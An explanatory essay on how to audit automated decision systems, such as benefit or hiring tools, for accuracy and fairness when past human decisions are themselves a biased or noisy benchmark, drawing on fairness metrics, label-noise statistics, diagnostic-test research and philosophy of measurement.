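# Judging whether a system decides correctly when human decisions are not a reliable benchmark

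## What a fairness audit compares a system with

An outcome-based fairness audit examines how a system's decisions turn out for different groups of people. The system might screen job applications, score borrowers or sort claims for a public benefit. The auditor does not need to know how the software reaches its decisions. Some measures need only the decision in each case and the group the person belongs to, but many of the standard ones also need the decision the person should have received.

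New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act provides for assessments of high-risk systems, including their effect on fundamental rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. An audit can examine a system's reasoning instead of its outcomes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a system can apply different rules to two groups and still produce matching results, for instance if it favours one group for one trait and marks it down for another, so that the effects cancel. An auditor has to examine the system's reasoning to detect this.

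Organisations often bring in automated systems because they have lost confidence in the people who used to decide. Human decisions can be biased, erring in a consistent direction, and noisy, varying between similar cases when they should not. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) collects examples of bias from several fields, including supervisors who gave Black employees lower performance ratings than white employees, and doctors who ordered fewer diagnostic tests for chest-pain patients who were Black or uninsured. An auditor has to establish whether the new system's decisions are right, but the most plentiful record to compare them with is usually the old human decisions.

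### Decisions and correct decisions

A benefit office, for example, either grants or refuses each claim, and here granting counts as the positive decision. The correct decision is the one the office ought to make, whether or not anybody knows what it is. A table of the system's decisions against the correct ones has four cells.

| | Correct decision: grant | Correct decision: refuse |
|---|---|---|
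| **System grants** | true positive | false positive |
| **System refuses** | false negative | true negative |

A "positive" is a "yes" decision, whether or not it is good for the person. In a fraud investigation, the "yes" might be a decision to flag somebody as a suspect, and a false positive would then harm that person. In the benefit office, a false positive is a grant to somebody who isn't entitled to it, and a false negative is the refusal of a valid claim.

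Auditors fill in one such table for each group and turn the counts into rates:

- true positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of deserving claims that the system grants;
- false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of undeserving claims that the system grants;
- false negative rate = 100% minus the true positive rate, the share of deserving claims that the system refuses;
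- selection rate = all grants ÷ all claims.

To calculate the true and false positive rates, an auditor has to know which claims were deserving, because the true positive rate divides by the number of deserving claims and the false positive rate by the number of undeserving ones. The selection rate is the share of all claims that the system approved, so an auditor can calculate it without knowing which claims were deserving.

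A fairness measure compares such rates between groups. Statistical parity (or demographic parity) requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so that belonging to one group or the other doesn't change the chance of a grant for deserving claimants or for undeserving ones. Yu and Xi (2021) note in *Testing Relative Fairness in Human Decisions With Machine Learning* that nobody can evaluate equalized odds without a set of decisions to treat as the truth.

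Researchers have proposed many other definitions. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) reduce them to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence corresponds to statistical parity and separation to equalized odds. Sufficiency concerns the rows of the table. It requires that, among people who received the same decision from the system, the share who deserved a grant not depend on their group.

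| Measure | What has to match between the groups | Needs the correct decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (independence) | share of all claims that the system grants | no |
| Equalized odds (separation) | share of deserving claims that the system grants, and share of undeserving claims that it grants | yes |
| Sufficiency | share of deserving claims among the grants, and among the refusals | yes |

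Barocas and colleagues hold that none of these definitions is enough to support a conclusive claim of fairness, and that a system can satisfy one of them while making blatantly unfair decisions. For example, an office could satisfy statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, by granting the 500 most deserving claims from one group and 500 randomly chosen claims from another group of the same size.

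### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test of selection rates comes from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that has the highest selection rate. A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

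The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are very small or a special recruitment drive has made one group's applicants untypical. Ferrara, who finds the same threshold in audits of algorithms, objects to comparing a single ratio with a fixed cutoff, because chance produces false alarms in small groups and real gaps in large groups go unnoticed. The EEOC's technical document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the existing requirements might apply to selection software that uses artificial intelligence.

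Such measures are popular because they require little data. Dong and colleagues observe that an auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group, but they also explain why this is often not enough. Groups can differ in their base rates, meaning the share of members for whom "yes" is the correct decision. If a disease is more common in one group, doctors who treat exactly the right patients will prescribe more often in that group, so the selection rates will differ even though the doctors made no mistakes. Selection rates can also be equal when decisions are poor. American football's Rooney Rule requires teams to interview a certain number of minority candidates for senior posts, and a team can meet the quota by choosing weaker candidates to interview.

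The 1978 guidelines allow for gaps between groups that have an innocent explanation. An employer whose test has an adverse impact may go on using it after validating it, for instance by showing that test scores correlate with later job performance. But this validation requires a record of correct decisions, with job performance standing in for "should have hired". Some of the permitted measures of performance are counts, such as production rate or absenteeism. Others are supervisors' ratings, for which the EEOC asked for care "in view of the possibility of bias in subjective evaluations" and for safeguards to keep an employee's test score from influencing the rating. So a measure that needs no record of correct decisions can flag a gap, but an employer who wants to justify the gap needs such a record, and may have to build it from human judgements that are themselves open to doubt.

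The guidelines' legal standing is uncertain. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued in June by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and push employers towards decisions based on race. Part of its reasoning resembles the point about base rates, that a workforce can be unbalanced for many innocent reasons. On its reading, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively related to the job, so most employers would not need a validation study, or a benchmark for one.

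Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face claims over unequal effects. The guidelines were still in effect when the department wrote the opinion. In July the US Office of Personnel Management struck references to them from the rules for federal hiring, and by October a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still use the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule.

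### When past decisions fill the column

To calculate a system's error rates, an auditor compares its decisions with a record of decisions treated as correct. This record is the benchmark, which many authors call "ground truth", and the answer recorded for a single case is a label. If people supplied the labels, doubts about their reliability also apply to the benchmark. Yu and Xi describe an example from hate speech research, where annotators had labelled posts in African American English as hate speech more often than other posts in several collections of social media posts. The annotators may have been biased, in which case the labels need correcting, or those posts may have been more offensive on average, in which case the labels should stand. The labels would look the same either way, so only a separate record of the right answers could show which explanation is correct.

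In an invented example, groups A and B have each submitted 1,000 benefit claims, and 500 from each group are deserving. Past officials decided every claim from group A correctly. In group B, they correctly refused all 500 undeserving claims but also refused 100 of the 500 deserving ones. Their records for group B therefore contain 400 grants and 600 refusals.

Now suppose that the office installs a system that decides every single claim correctly, and that an auditor checks it against the officials' file. In group A the system and the officials agree on everything. In group B the audit produces this table:

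| Group B | Officials granted | Officials refused |
|---|---|---|
| **System grants** | 400 | 100 |
| **System refuses** | 0 | 500 |

The top right-hand cell holds the 100 claims that the officials wrongly refused and the system rightly granted. Because the auditor assumes the officials were correct, these claims count as false positives. The false positive rate is therefore 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7%, in group B and 0% in group A. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, but equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so a flawless system fails. The system also wrongly appears to be too lenient toward group B, granting one in six of the claims it should have refused.

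A second system copies the officials. Measured against their recorded decisions, it makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. Like the officials, it refuses 100 people in group B who deserve a grant. An auditor who knew the correct decisions would find a false negative rate of 20% in group B and 0% in group A.

| | False positive rate, against the officials | False negative rate, against the officials | False positive rate, against the correct decisions | False negative rate, against the correct decisions |
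|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawless system, group A** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Flawless system, group B** | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Copying system, group A** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Copying system, group B** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A buyer who compared the two systems on overall accuracy would also pick the copying system, because it agrees with the officials on all 2,000 claims, while the flawless system agrees on 1,900, or 95%. A system that corrected only 50 of the 100 wrongful refusals would show a false positive rate of 50 ÷ 600, or 8.3%, in group B, and each further correction would raise that rate. These figures are one instance of a general formula for the distortion. A developer told to close the gap between the groups could do so by making the system refuse deserving people again.

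Comparing selection rates ignores whether decisions are correct, but it does better on these figures because it raises suspicion about the copying system and not the flawless one. The flawless system grants 50% of claims in each group. The copying system grants 50% in group A and 40% in group B, a ratio of 0.8. If the office borrowed the four-fifths rule from employment law, the copying system would just pass. But with 1,000 claims in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap of ten percentage points, so an investigator could still treat the gap as significant.

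It does this only because both groups happen to contain 500 deserving claims. Suppose instead that group B had 400 deserving claims and the officials granted exactly those. The selection rates would again be 50% and 40%, but nobody would have been wronged. An auditor who knows only the decisions and each claimant's group cannot tell these two situations apart.

Blunt (2025), in *Golem.AI*, compares this problem to what the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch called the experimenter's regress. Scientists know that a new instrument works if it gives the correct result, but they may have no way to know the correct result without a working instrument. Blunt argues that testing a decision system by how well it matches past human decisions assumes those decisions were correct, and that anyone who promises to improve on them needs a standard that does not come from the people who made them.

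An office that distrusts its officials' decisions has a weaker case for replacing them if they are good enough to serve as the audit's benchmark. Otherwise, the audit needs another benchmark, and people disagree about whether a neutral one is possible.

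## Whether a neutral standard can exist when human judgement is in doubt

In the invented benefit office, the example itself supplied the correct decisions. A real office would have to find them, and several writers argue that it cannot do so without relying on the judgement it has come to distrust. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To show that a system decides better than the officials it replaces, an auditor must know the correct decision in each case.
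2. Auditors can learn the correct decisions only through human judgement.
3. Human judgement of these cases is unreliable.
4. Nobody can learn the truth from an unreliable source without first checking it against a reliable one.
5. Therefore no auditor can show that the system decides better than the officials.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The same reasoning also implies that no auditor could show the system to be worse than the officials, so the argument is not a reason to keep them.

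The claim that human judgement is unreliable also needs evidence. Some of that evidence can be gathered without knowing the correct decision, because two officials who decide the same file differently cannot both be right. But showing bias often requires knowing something about which decisions were correct. For example, to show that doctors are biased when they order fewer tests for uninsured patients with chest pain, somebody must find out whether those patients need the tests as often as other patients do.

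In *Golem.AI*, Blunt likens the problem to the experimenter's regress. One solution Blunt considers is to train the system to imitate an official who takes great care over each file, then run it at speed. But nobody has shown that the careful official decides better, and long deliberation might override sound intuitions. People are then left to trust the developers' choice of data and methods.

Collins and Pinch found that scientists escape the regress by debating until they agree on what counts as a valid result. Blunt recommends something similar for decision systems, with public scrutiny and democratic oversight. Agreement would give auditors a shared benchmark, but it would not show that the benchmark is right, since the distrusted officials may also have agreed with one another.

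### The problem of the criterion

People need a method to tell true appearances from false ones. But to know that the method works, they have to check that it sorts appearances correctly, and for that they must already know which ones are true. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus described this circular problem and Montaigne revived it in the late 1500s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*.

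Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explained the difficulty with a pile of apples. Anyone can sort the good apples from the bad because bad ones have a recognisable look, feel and taste, but we have no such test for beliefs. Chisholm separated the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. A sceptic holds that each answer depends on the other, so we can have neither. Chisholm called people who begin with a method "methodists" and people who begin with particular cases "particularists". David Hume, a methodist, accepted only beliefs he could trace to sensation, which left him unable to say that physical objects exist. G. E. Moore, a particularist, would hold up a hand, insist that he knew it was a hand, and reject any theory that implied otherwise.

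A methodist auditor might let a panel of three senior officials settle every disputed claim, and accept whatever the panel decides. A particularist auditor might begin with a few claims where nobody could seriously dispute the right decision, such as one that an official refused after misreading the claimant's date of birth. The auditor would then judge officials, panels and software by how they handle such claims.

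Chisholm sided with the particularists. He thought that methodists start from a sweeping rule without any reason for choosing it over another, and that they may reject sound beliefs along with bad ones. He admitted that his own position begs the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sceptic's position does too, because the sceptic assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other.

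Chisholm also proposed a working rule of trusting the senses and memory unless something about the occasion gives a reason for doubt. This rule helps an auditor less than it helps a person looking at a hand, because the office already has reasons to doubt its officials. But those reasons usually apply to some kinds of claim more than others, and the auditor can still trust the officials' judgement of the rest.

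### Trusting a procedure

Scientists face the same circle when they measure things. The main example in *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) comes from Hasok Chang's history of temperature. Chemists need an accurate thermometer to find out how hot some water is, but they need to know how hot the water is to check the thermometer. Williams quotes the philosopher of science Julian Reiss, who argues more generally that people can establish neither a quantity nor the accuracy of the procedure for measuring it unless they have independent access to one of them. Williams calls the political version "the fundamental problem of evaluation" and raises it against epistemic democracy, the view that democratic government is legitimate partly because it tends to reach correct decisions.

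One response is to let a procedure determine what counts as correct. In the crudest version, chemists declare that the temperature is whatever the thermometer reads. Williams rejects this because the thermometer could then never be wrong, whereas scientists have repeatedly found more accurate thermometers. An auditor who records the officials' past decisions as the correct answers makes the same kind of declaration, perhaps without meaning to.

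A subtler version concerns what goes into the procedure. Epistemic democrats often rely on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns a choice between a right option and a wrong one. If voters judge sincerely and independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chances improve as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

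So the majority's reliability depends on whether voters are more than 50% likely to decide correctly, and Williams argues that this is hard to find out without knowing which decisions were correct. His example is the 2016 Brexit referendum. If experts agree that campaign promises were misleading, and polls show that many voters believed them, we have a reason to doubt the result. But voters could still have chosen correctly despite believing the promises, or even because they believed them, if those false beliefs offset other mistakes.

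This objection also applies to inspections of a system's design. An inspector might find that the training data left out rural claimants, or that the developers never consulted a benefits lawyer. Those are real faults, but the inspector can't tell from them whether the system makes more mistakes than the officials did, because the officials' procedures had faults too.

### Unknown answers and missing answers

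The circular argument takes for granted that a correct decision exists. Sometimes the trouble is that nobody knows what it is, and sometimes there may be nothing to know. The political philosopher John Rawls drew a helpful distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

- **Perfect procedural justice:** people have an independent criterion of the right result and a procedure that guarantees it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, they can let one person cut the cake and take the last piece.
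- **Imperfect procedural justice:** people have an independent criterion but no procedure that guarantees the result. A court should convict the defendant only if the defendant committed the offence, but even a well-run trial can go wrong.
- **Pure procedural justice:** people have no independent criterion, and a result is fair because they followed a fair procedure. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets.

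An audit of error rates makes sense only where there is a procedure-independent standard, a criterion for the right result that does not depend on how anyone reached it. A city that allocates school places by lottery has no such standard. An auditor can check that the draw was random and that staff followed it, but no child was the correct one to admit, so there are no wrong admissions to count. Someone might defend a hiring committee in the same way, by saying that the right candidate is whoever the committee picks. On that view, the committee could never have been wrong, and the employer would have no errors to correct by bringing in software.

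Blunt holds that no objective standard exists for most complex decisions, and gives hiring, lending, sentencing and medical treatment as examples. These decisions differ a good deal in what could show whether they were correct.

| What could settle the decision | Example | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A later event | whether a borrower will repay | what refused applicants would have done, and whether repayment is all that matters |
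| A rule or a closer inquiry | whether a claimant's income is below the limit for a benefit | how to read a vague rule, and whether the inquirers made mistakes |
| Neither, because people contest the values | how long a sentence a burglar deserves | which values should count, and for how much |

Many decisions depend on both facts and values. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must estimate the risk that the defendant will not return to court, which is a question of fact, and then decide whether that risk is great enough to justify jail, which is a question of values.

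A test of the factual part of a decision can easily be mistaken for a test of the whole decision. Williams describes a study in which William Berger and Adam Sales used survey data to test whether American voters choose the presidential candidate who is better for economic growth. They found that voters have usually done so since 1980. In their statistical model, the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections if voters had judged the economy at random. Williams accepts that this may show that voters can judge which candidate is better for growth, but denies that it shows they can judge whom to elect, because other considerations sometimes outweigh growth. The same criticism applies to an auditor who scores lending decisions by repayment alone.

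A correct decision may exist even when people disagree over values, since one side may be right but unable to convince the other. An audit still faces much the same problem as if there were no correct decision, because nobody can draw up a list of correct decisions that both sides accept. The auditor can, however, draw up a separate list for each set of values and report whether the verdict on the system changes.

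### What counts as a better decision

Some legal scholars think doubts about machines have received too much weight. European data protection law gives individuals a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considered four possible justifications for this right: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and wider social effects such as concentrations of power. He concluded that none of them supports a general right to a human decision.

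Huq argues that when people and machine-learning tools can both perform a task, the tools will often produce fewer false positives and false negatives overall. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments in which 20% of the defendants whom judges released reoffended, and the researchers estimated that relying on a forecasting tool could halve that rate. He takes seriously the worry that errors may fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, but argues that returning to human officials would not fix this, because they can distribute errors just as unequally while making more of them. He also doubts that human reasoning is any more transparent, and suggests that a claimant may find it less humiliating to deal with a machine than with a hurried stranger. He concludes that the law should encourage better machines, and that people might have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

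In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese argues that if machines work better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least a presumption against a right to a worse decision from a person. He says governments should design such systems thoughtfully, validate them before use and audit them repeatedly. He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a right.

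Neither Huq nor Coglianese wants machines to decide everything. Huq excludes decisions with an ethical component. He also excludes cases where the data are inadequate or nobody can define the outcome to predict, and notes that critics have made this complaint about software that rates teachers. Coglianese excludes fundamental value choices.

Huq's and Coglianese's arguments depend on audits, so they cannot resolve doubts about whether audits are possible. Huq's basic test of a well-calibrated tool is that it meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data, but applying the test requires somebody to recognise the flaws. Coglianese observes that developers can in principle correct a machine's biases mathematically, but only after somebody has measured them.

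A different objection, from Cox (2026) in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, is that Huq and Coglianese assume people know what a better decision would be. People can know all the facts of a case and still be unsure what they ought to do, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. Even a judge who sits alone can have it, so it is not the same as disagreement. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its designers intend. Cox illustrates that problem with a children's television programme in which the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but expressed it badly, whereas a person with normative uncertainty doesn't know what to ask for.

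A machine built to follow the most plausible theory of what a judge should do can decide badly. In one of two cases Cox describes, a judge thinks there is a 51% chance that the correct theory is one under which either party may win, and a 49% chance that it is one under which only the plaintiff may win. A machine that follows the more likely theory might rule for the defendant, even though a ruling for the plaintiff would be acceptable under both theories.

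In the other case, the judge is 90% confident in a theory under which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one under which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one, ruling for the plaintiff is the better choice in expectation. Cox warns that such calculations require a common scale for measuring mistakes, which rival theories may not share, and does not claim to have a general solution.

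Even a complete record of correct decisions may not show an auditor which of two systems is better, because the answer can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that system X refuses 10 deserving claims and grants 40 undeserving ones, while system Y refuses 30 deserving claims and grants 10 undeserving ones. System Y makes fewer mistakes, 40 against 50. But if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant, system X does less harm. An auditor who is unsure whether it is that much worse cannot say which system is better.

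Cox thinks that Huq's exception for ethical decisions rested partly on what machines could not yet do, and that it has weakened now that language models can write plausible legal opinions. In Cox's view, the choice between people and machines is better based on how much should be decided in advance. A fixed rule suits a self-driving car because drivers have no time to deliberate in an emergency. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, and may do better to decide them one at a time.

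This argument is stronger against fixing a standard in advance than for trusting human judges. Cox appeals to an instinct that wise judges take their uncertainty into account, but does not show how often real judges do. Cox also argues that judges who do so will generally not explain how in their written opinions. If so, auditors cannot expect to learn the judges' standard by reading those opinions.

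### Starting from the clearest cases

Officials who make many mistakes on complicated claims may make almost none on simple ones, so the premise that human judgement is unreliable is too general. Chisholm's particularist, who starts from particular cases rather than a general criterion, can test the system against officials' decisions on the simple claims.

Chemists tried something similar when they checked thermometers at fixed points such as the boiling point of water. Williams objects that impurities can change water's boiling point, so it may not be fixed, and that a thermometer that reads correctly there may be wrong at every other temperature.

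He raises the same objections against the philosopher David Estlund, who proposed judging democracies by whether they avoid "primary bads" such as war, famine, economic collapse and genocide. People dispute which events belong on the list, and whether a particular war counts. A democracy that avoids catastrophes may still do badly on ordinary questions, since voters have less reason to take care when less is at stake.

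A benefit office can deal with the first difficulty more easily than Estlund can, because it is free to leave any disputed claim out of its test. The second difficulty remains. The auditor learns something important if the system fails on clear cases, but after a pass still knows little about how it handles complicated claims, where the officials were least reliable and a better system would be most useful.

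### When checking is easier than deciding

People may be good at recognising a correct answer even when they are poor at finding one. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example, since a simple program can verify every step of a proof that no mathematician could find.

Some public decisions also have this feature. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. People chose the pipes instead, with a far lower hit rate. Predicting which buried pipes are defective is hard, but a crew can dig one up and examine it, so the comparison between people and software did not depend on anyone's skill at prediction.

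Checking can also be more reliable because the checker has better evidence. An official with ten minutes for each claim will miss things that a reviewer with a full day and access to bank records can find. Blunt's doubt about careful officials has less force here because the reviewer has more information about the claimant, not just more time to think.

But a crew learns nothing about the pipes it leaves in the ground, and a reviewer who has read every document may still not know how long a prison sentence should be.

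### Improving a poor standard

The history of the thermometer suggests that an unreliable source can be useful before anyone has checked it against a reliable one. In Chang's account, which Williams summarises, people began with their own sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids changed volume as things felt hotter or colder, and built thermoscopes, which registered changes in temperature more accurately than sensation but had no numerical scale. Later they added numbers, using the boiling point of water as a fixed point. When they found that the boiling point was less steady than they had thought, they replaced it with the temperature of steam.

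Epistemic iteration is Chang's term for a process in which people repeatedly use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct their starting point. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that this applies to all measurement, including tests of people's sense of smell.

A benefit office could work the same way. It would start with its officials' decisions and ask senior reviewers to re-examine the claims where the system disagrees with the officials. The reviewers would correct the file, and the office would then use it to look for weaknesses in the system, the officials and the reviewers.

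Williams prefers this kind of "coherentist" solution to one that puts the procedure first. In his version, experts study both how elections work and how the resulting decisions turn out, and revise each set of judgements in light of the other. If they judged an election reliable but later conclude that it led to a disastrous war, they reconsider their judgement of the election, the war or both.

He also sees problems. The process aims for judgements that fit together, but judgements can fit together without being true. The public needs reasons to trust the experts, who may have career incentives to confirm their institutions' biases. And citizens who hear that their democracy performs badly may vote less carefully, so publishing the verdict could itself affect how well the democracy performs. An office's staff and claimants might also change their behaviour after an audit is published.

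Judgements can agree with each other and still be wrong. Between 1935 and 1941, several measurements of the speed of light, made by different methods, agreed closely on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. Raymond Birge, who had recommended that value, later suggested that experimenters search for faults in their equipment only until the result comes close to the accepted figure. The error emerged in the 1940s, partly because engineers locating aircraft by radar found that the accepted value gave wrong distances.

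Reviewers who can see the system's decision may stop examining a case once they find a reason to agree with the system. The office can reduce this risk by hiding both the system's decision and the official's, but this won't remove mistakes that reviewers make because they had the same training as the official.

### Comparing without a full answer key

The remaining premise is that an auditor must know the correct decision in each case. An agency choosing between its officials and a system may need to know much less. As Coglianese and Lai (2022) put it in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the question is whether human or digital algorithms will work better, not whether the digital ones are perfect.

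In the invented benefit office, the flawless system and the officials disagreed on 100 of the 2,000 claims. Each claim must be either granted or refused, so exactly one side is right in each disagreement. On the other 1,900 claims, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims don't affect which is more accurate. An auditor comparing their accuracy therefore needs to investigate only the 100 disagreements.

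The investigators need not be perfect. Suppose a different system is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the officials in 30, and that the investigators reach the correct answer 80% of the time whichever side is right. On average, they will side with the system in 56 of the 70 cases where it is right and 6 of the 30 where it is wrong, or 62 in total. They understate the system's lead but still correctly find that it is right more often than the officials.

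The result can reverse if the investigators share the officials' habits. Suppose they always back the officials when the officials are right, but recognise the system's correct answers only half the time. They will then side with the system in 35 cases and with the officials in 65, so the officials will appear more accurate than the system when they are actually less accurate.

Even a sound comparison leaves out the claims on which the system and the officials agreed. If both refused the same 200 deserving people, an auditor who studied only disagreements would never find them. The auditor also could not calculate either side's false negative rate for each group without knowing how many of the claims that were not re-examined were deserving.

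## What can be calculated when the benchmark contains errors

An auditor who does not have the correct decisions may still know roughly how often the recorded ones are wrong. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the record, the auditor can use that error rate to work out how far the errors distort a measured false positive rate.

### How label errors distort an error rate

Take a benefit office's file of past claims, with granting as the "yes" decision, and five quantities:

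- p, the share of all claims that deserve a grant;
- s, the share of deserving claims that the file labels as grants;
- c, the share of undeserving claims that the file labels as refusals;
- t, the system's true positive rate;
- f, the system's false positive rate.

An auditor who trusts the file takes every claim labelled as a refusal and finds what share of them the system granted. Those claims are a mixture. Some are deserving claims that the officials wrongly refused. They make up p(1 − s) of all claims, and the system grants a share t of them. The others are undeserving claims that the officials rightly refused. They make up (1 − p)c of all claims, and the system grants a share f of them. Adding up the grants and dividing by the number of labelled refusals gives:

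measured false positive rate = [p(1 − s)t + (1 − p)cf] ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

In group B of the invented office, half the claims were deserving, and the officials granted 80% of those and none of the others. So p is 0.5, s is 0.8 and c is 1. For the flawless system, t is 1 and f is 0. The formula gives 0.1 ÷ 0.6, the same 16.7% as before.

Wrongful refusals in the file do not change the measured true positive rate, because every claim labelled as a grant still deserves one. Wrongful grants do distort it. If half of all claims deserved a grant, and the officials had granted all of those and 20% of the rest, a system with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would appear to grant only 76.7% of deserving claims.

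Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new test against a reference standard, the best available way to tell whether a patient has the disease. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives an equivalent formula and rearranges it to calculate the new test's true accuracy. In one example with 110 patients, the new test seems to detect 76% of sick patients and clear 80% of healthy ones. If the reference standard detects 90% of the sick and clears 85% of the healthy, the new test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard instead detects 75% and clears 90%, the new test's true figures are 85% and 100%.

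The correction therefore depends heavily on what the researcher believes about the reference standard. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) explains that two older correction methods also require the researcher to supply the standard's accuracy. A benefit office could estimate its officials' accuracy by thoroughly investigating a random sample of old claims, but it would then need to trust the investigators.

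### When the labels are worse for one group

The distortion matters most to a fairness audit when it differs between groups. In each row below, the system grants 90% of deserving claims in both groups, and the auditor measures that rate correctly. The officials never grant an undeserving claim but sometimes refuse a deserving one.

| Situation | True false positive rate, A and B | Measured false positive rate, A and B |
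|---|---|---|
| Officials wrongly refuse 20% of deserving claims in B only | 10% and 10% | 10% and 23.3% |
| Same officials, but the system is laxer towards A | 23.3% and 10% | 23.3% and 23.3% |
| Officials wrongly refuse 20% of deserving claims in both groups, but B has fewer deserving claims | 10% and 10% | 23.3% and 13.8% |

Half of the claims in each group are deserving, except in the last row, where the share in group B is 20%. The first system treats the groups alike but fails equalized odds. The second passes, although it grants undeserving claims more than twice as often in group A as in group B. As the last row shows, a gap can appear even when the labels are equally good for both groups, because a larger share of refusals are wrongful in a group with more deserving claims.

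*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when a system looks fair on faulty labels, its true unfairness is proportional to the difference in label error between the groups. This unfairness also grows as the system fits the faulty labels more closely, so a system with higher measured accuracy can be less fair.

An auditor who does not know the label error rates can still calculate how large they would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict reoffending, where a high-risk rating is the "yes" and arrest stands in for offending. It assumes that the arrest record is complete for Black defendants but misses some white defendants who reoffended, without assuming which ones.

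ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial tool, gave Black defendants more false positives and fewer false negatives than white defendants. One popular explanation was that these gaps merely reflected different rates of rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues supposed that enough white reoffenders had gone unrecorded, 12% of all white defendants, to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The gaps grew under most ways of dividing these unrecorded reoffenders between high and low ratings.

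Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being recorded, a standard statistical test would reject the same claim about reoffending. A tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but that finding could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both figures are worst cases, because the calculation assumes that the unrecorded reoffenders have the scores that change the result most, but arrest records alone cannot rule them out.

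### Errors that the system shares with its benchmark

The formula assumes that the system is as likely to grant a deserving claim that the officials refused as one that they granted. This is false for the copying system from the invented office, which refuses exactly the people the officials refused. In group B it grants 80% of deserving claims and no undeserving ones, so the formula predicts a measured false positive rate of 13.3%, but the auditor would measure 0%.

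Even a moderate correlation between a test's errors and those of the reference standard can make the test look much better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference standard detects only 50%. If the two tests miss patients independently, a study will correctly measure the new test's detection rate as 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the study will measure it as 96%.

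When a new test and the reference standard both depend on experts whose readings vary, a study that ignores this variation will underestimate the new test, according to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*. The size of the error depends on how common the disease is and how well the experts agree. Noisy labels therefore tend to make a good system look worse than it is. Mistakes that the system shares with the benchmark have the opposite effect and can hide a bad system's faults, and an auditor may face both problems at once.

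### What disagreement proves

Some conclusions need no information about the labels' accuracy. Because exactly one side is wrong in each yes-or-no disagreement, two officials who disagree on a share d of claims must have error rates that add up to at least d. The exact relation is:

first official's error rate + second official's error rate = d + 2b

Here b is the share of claims that both get wrong, which counts twice because each official has made a mistake.

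Suppose that two officials decide the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 200 of them. Between them they have made at least 200 mistakes, so at least one of them is wrong at least 10% of the time. The office can calculate this without knowing the correct decision on any claim. But it cannot tell whether one official made all 200 of those mistakes or each made 100, or whether the officials were right on the 800 claims where they agreed.

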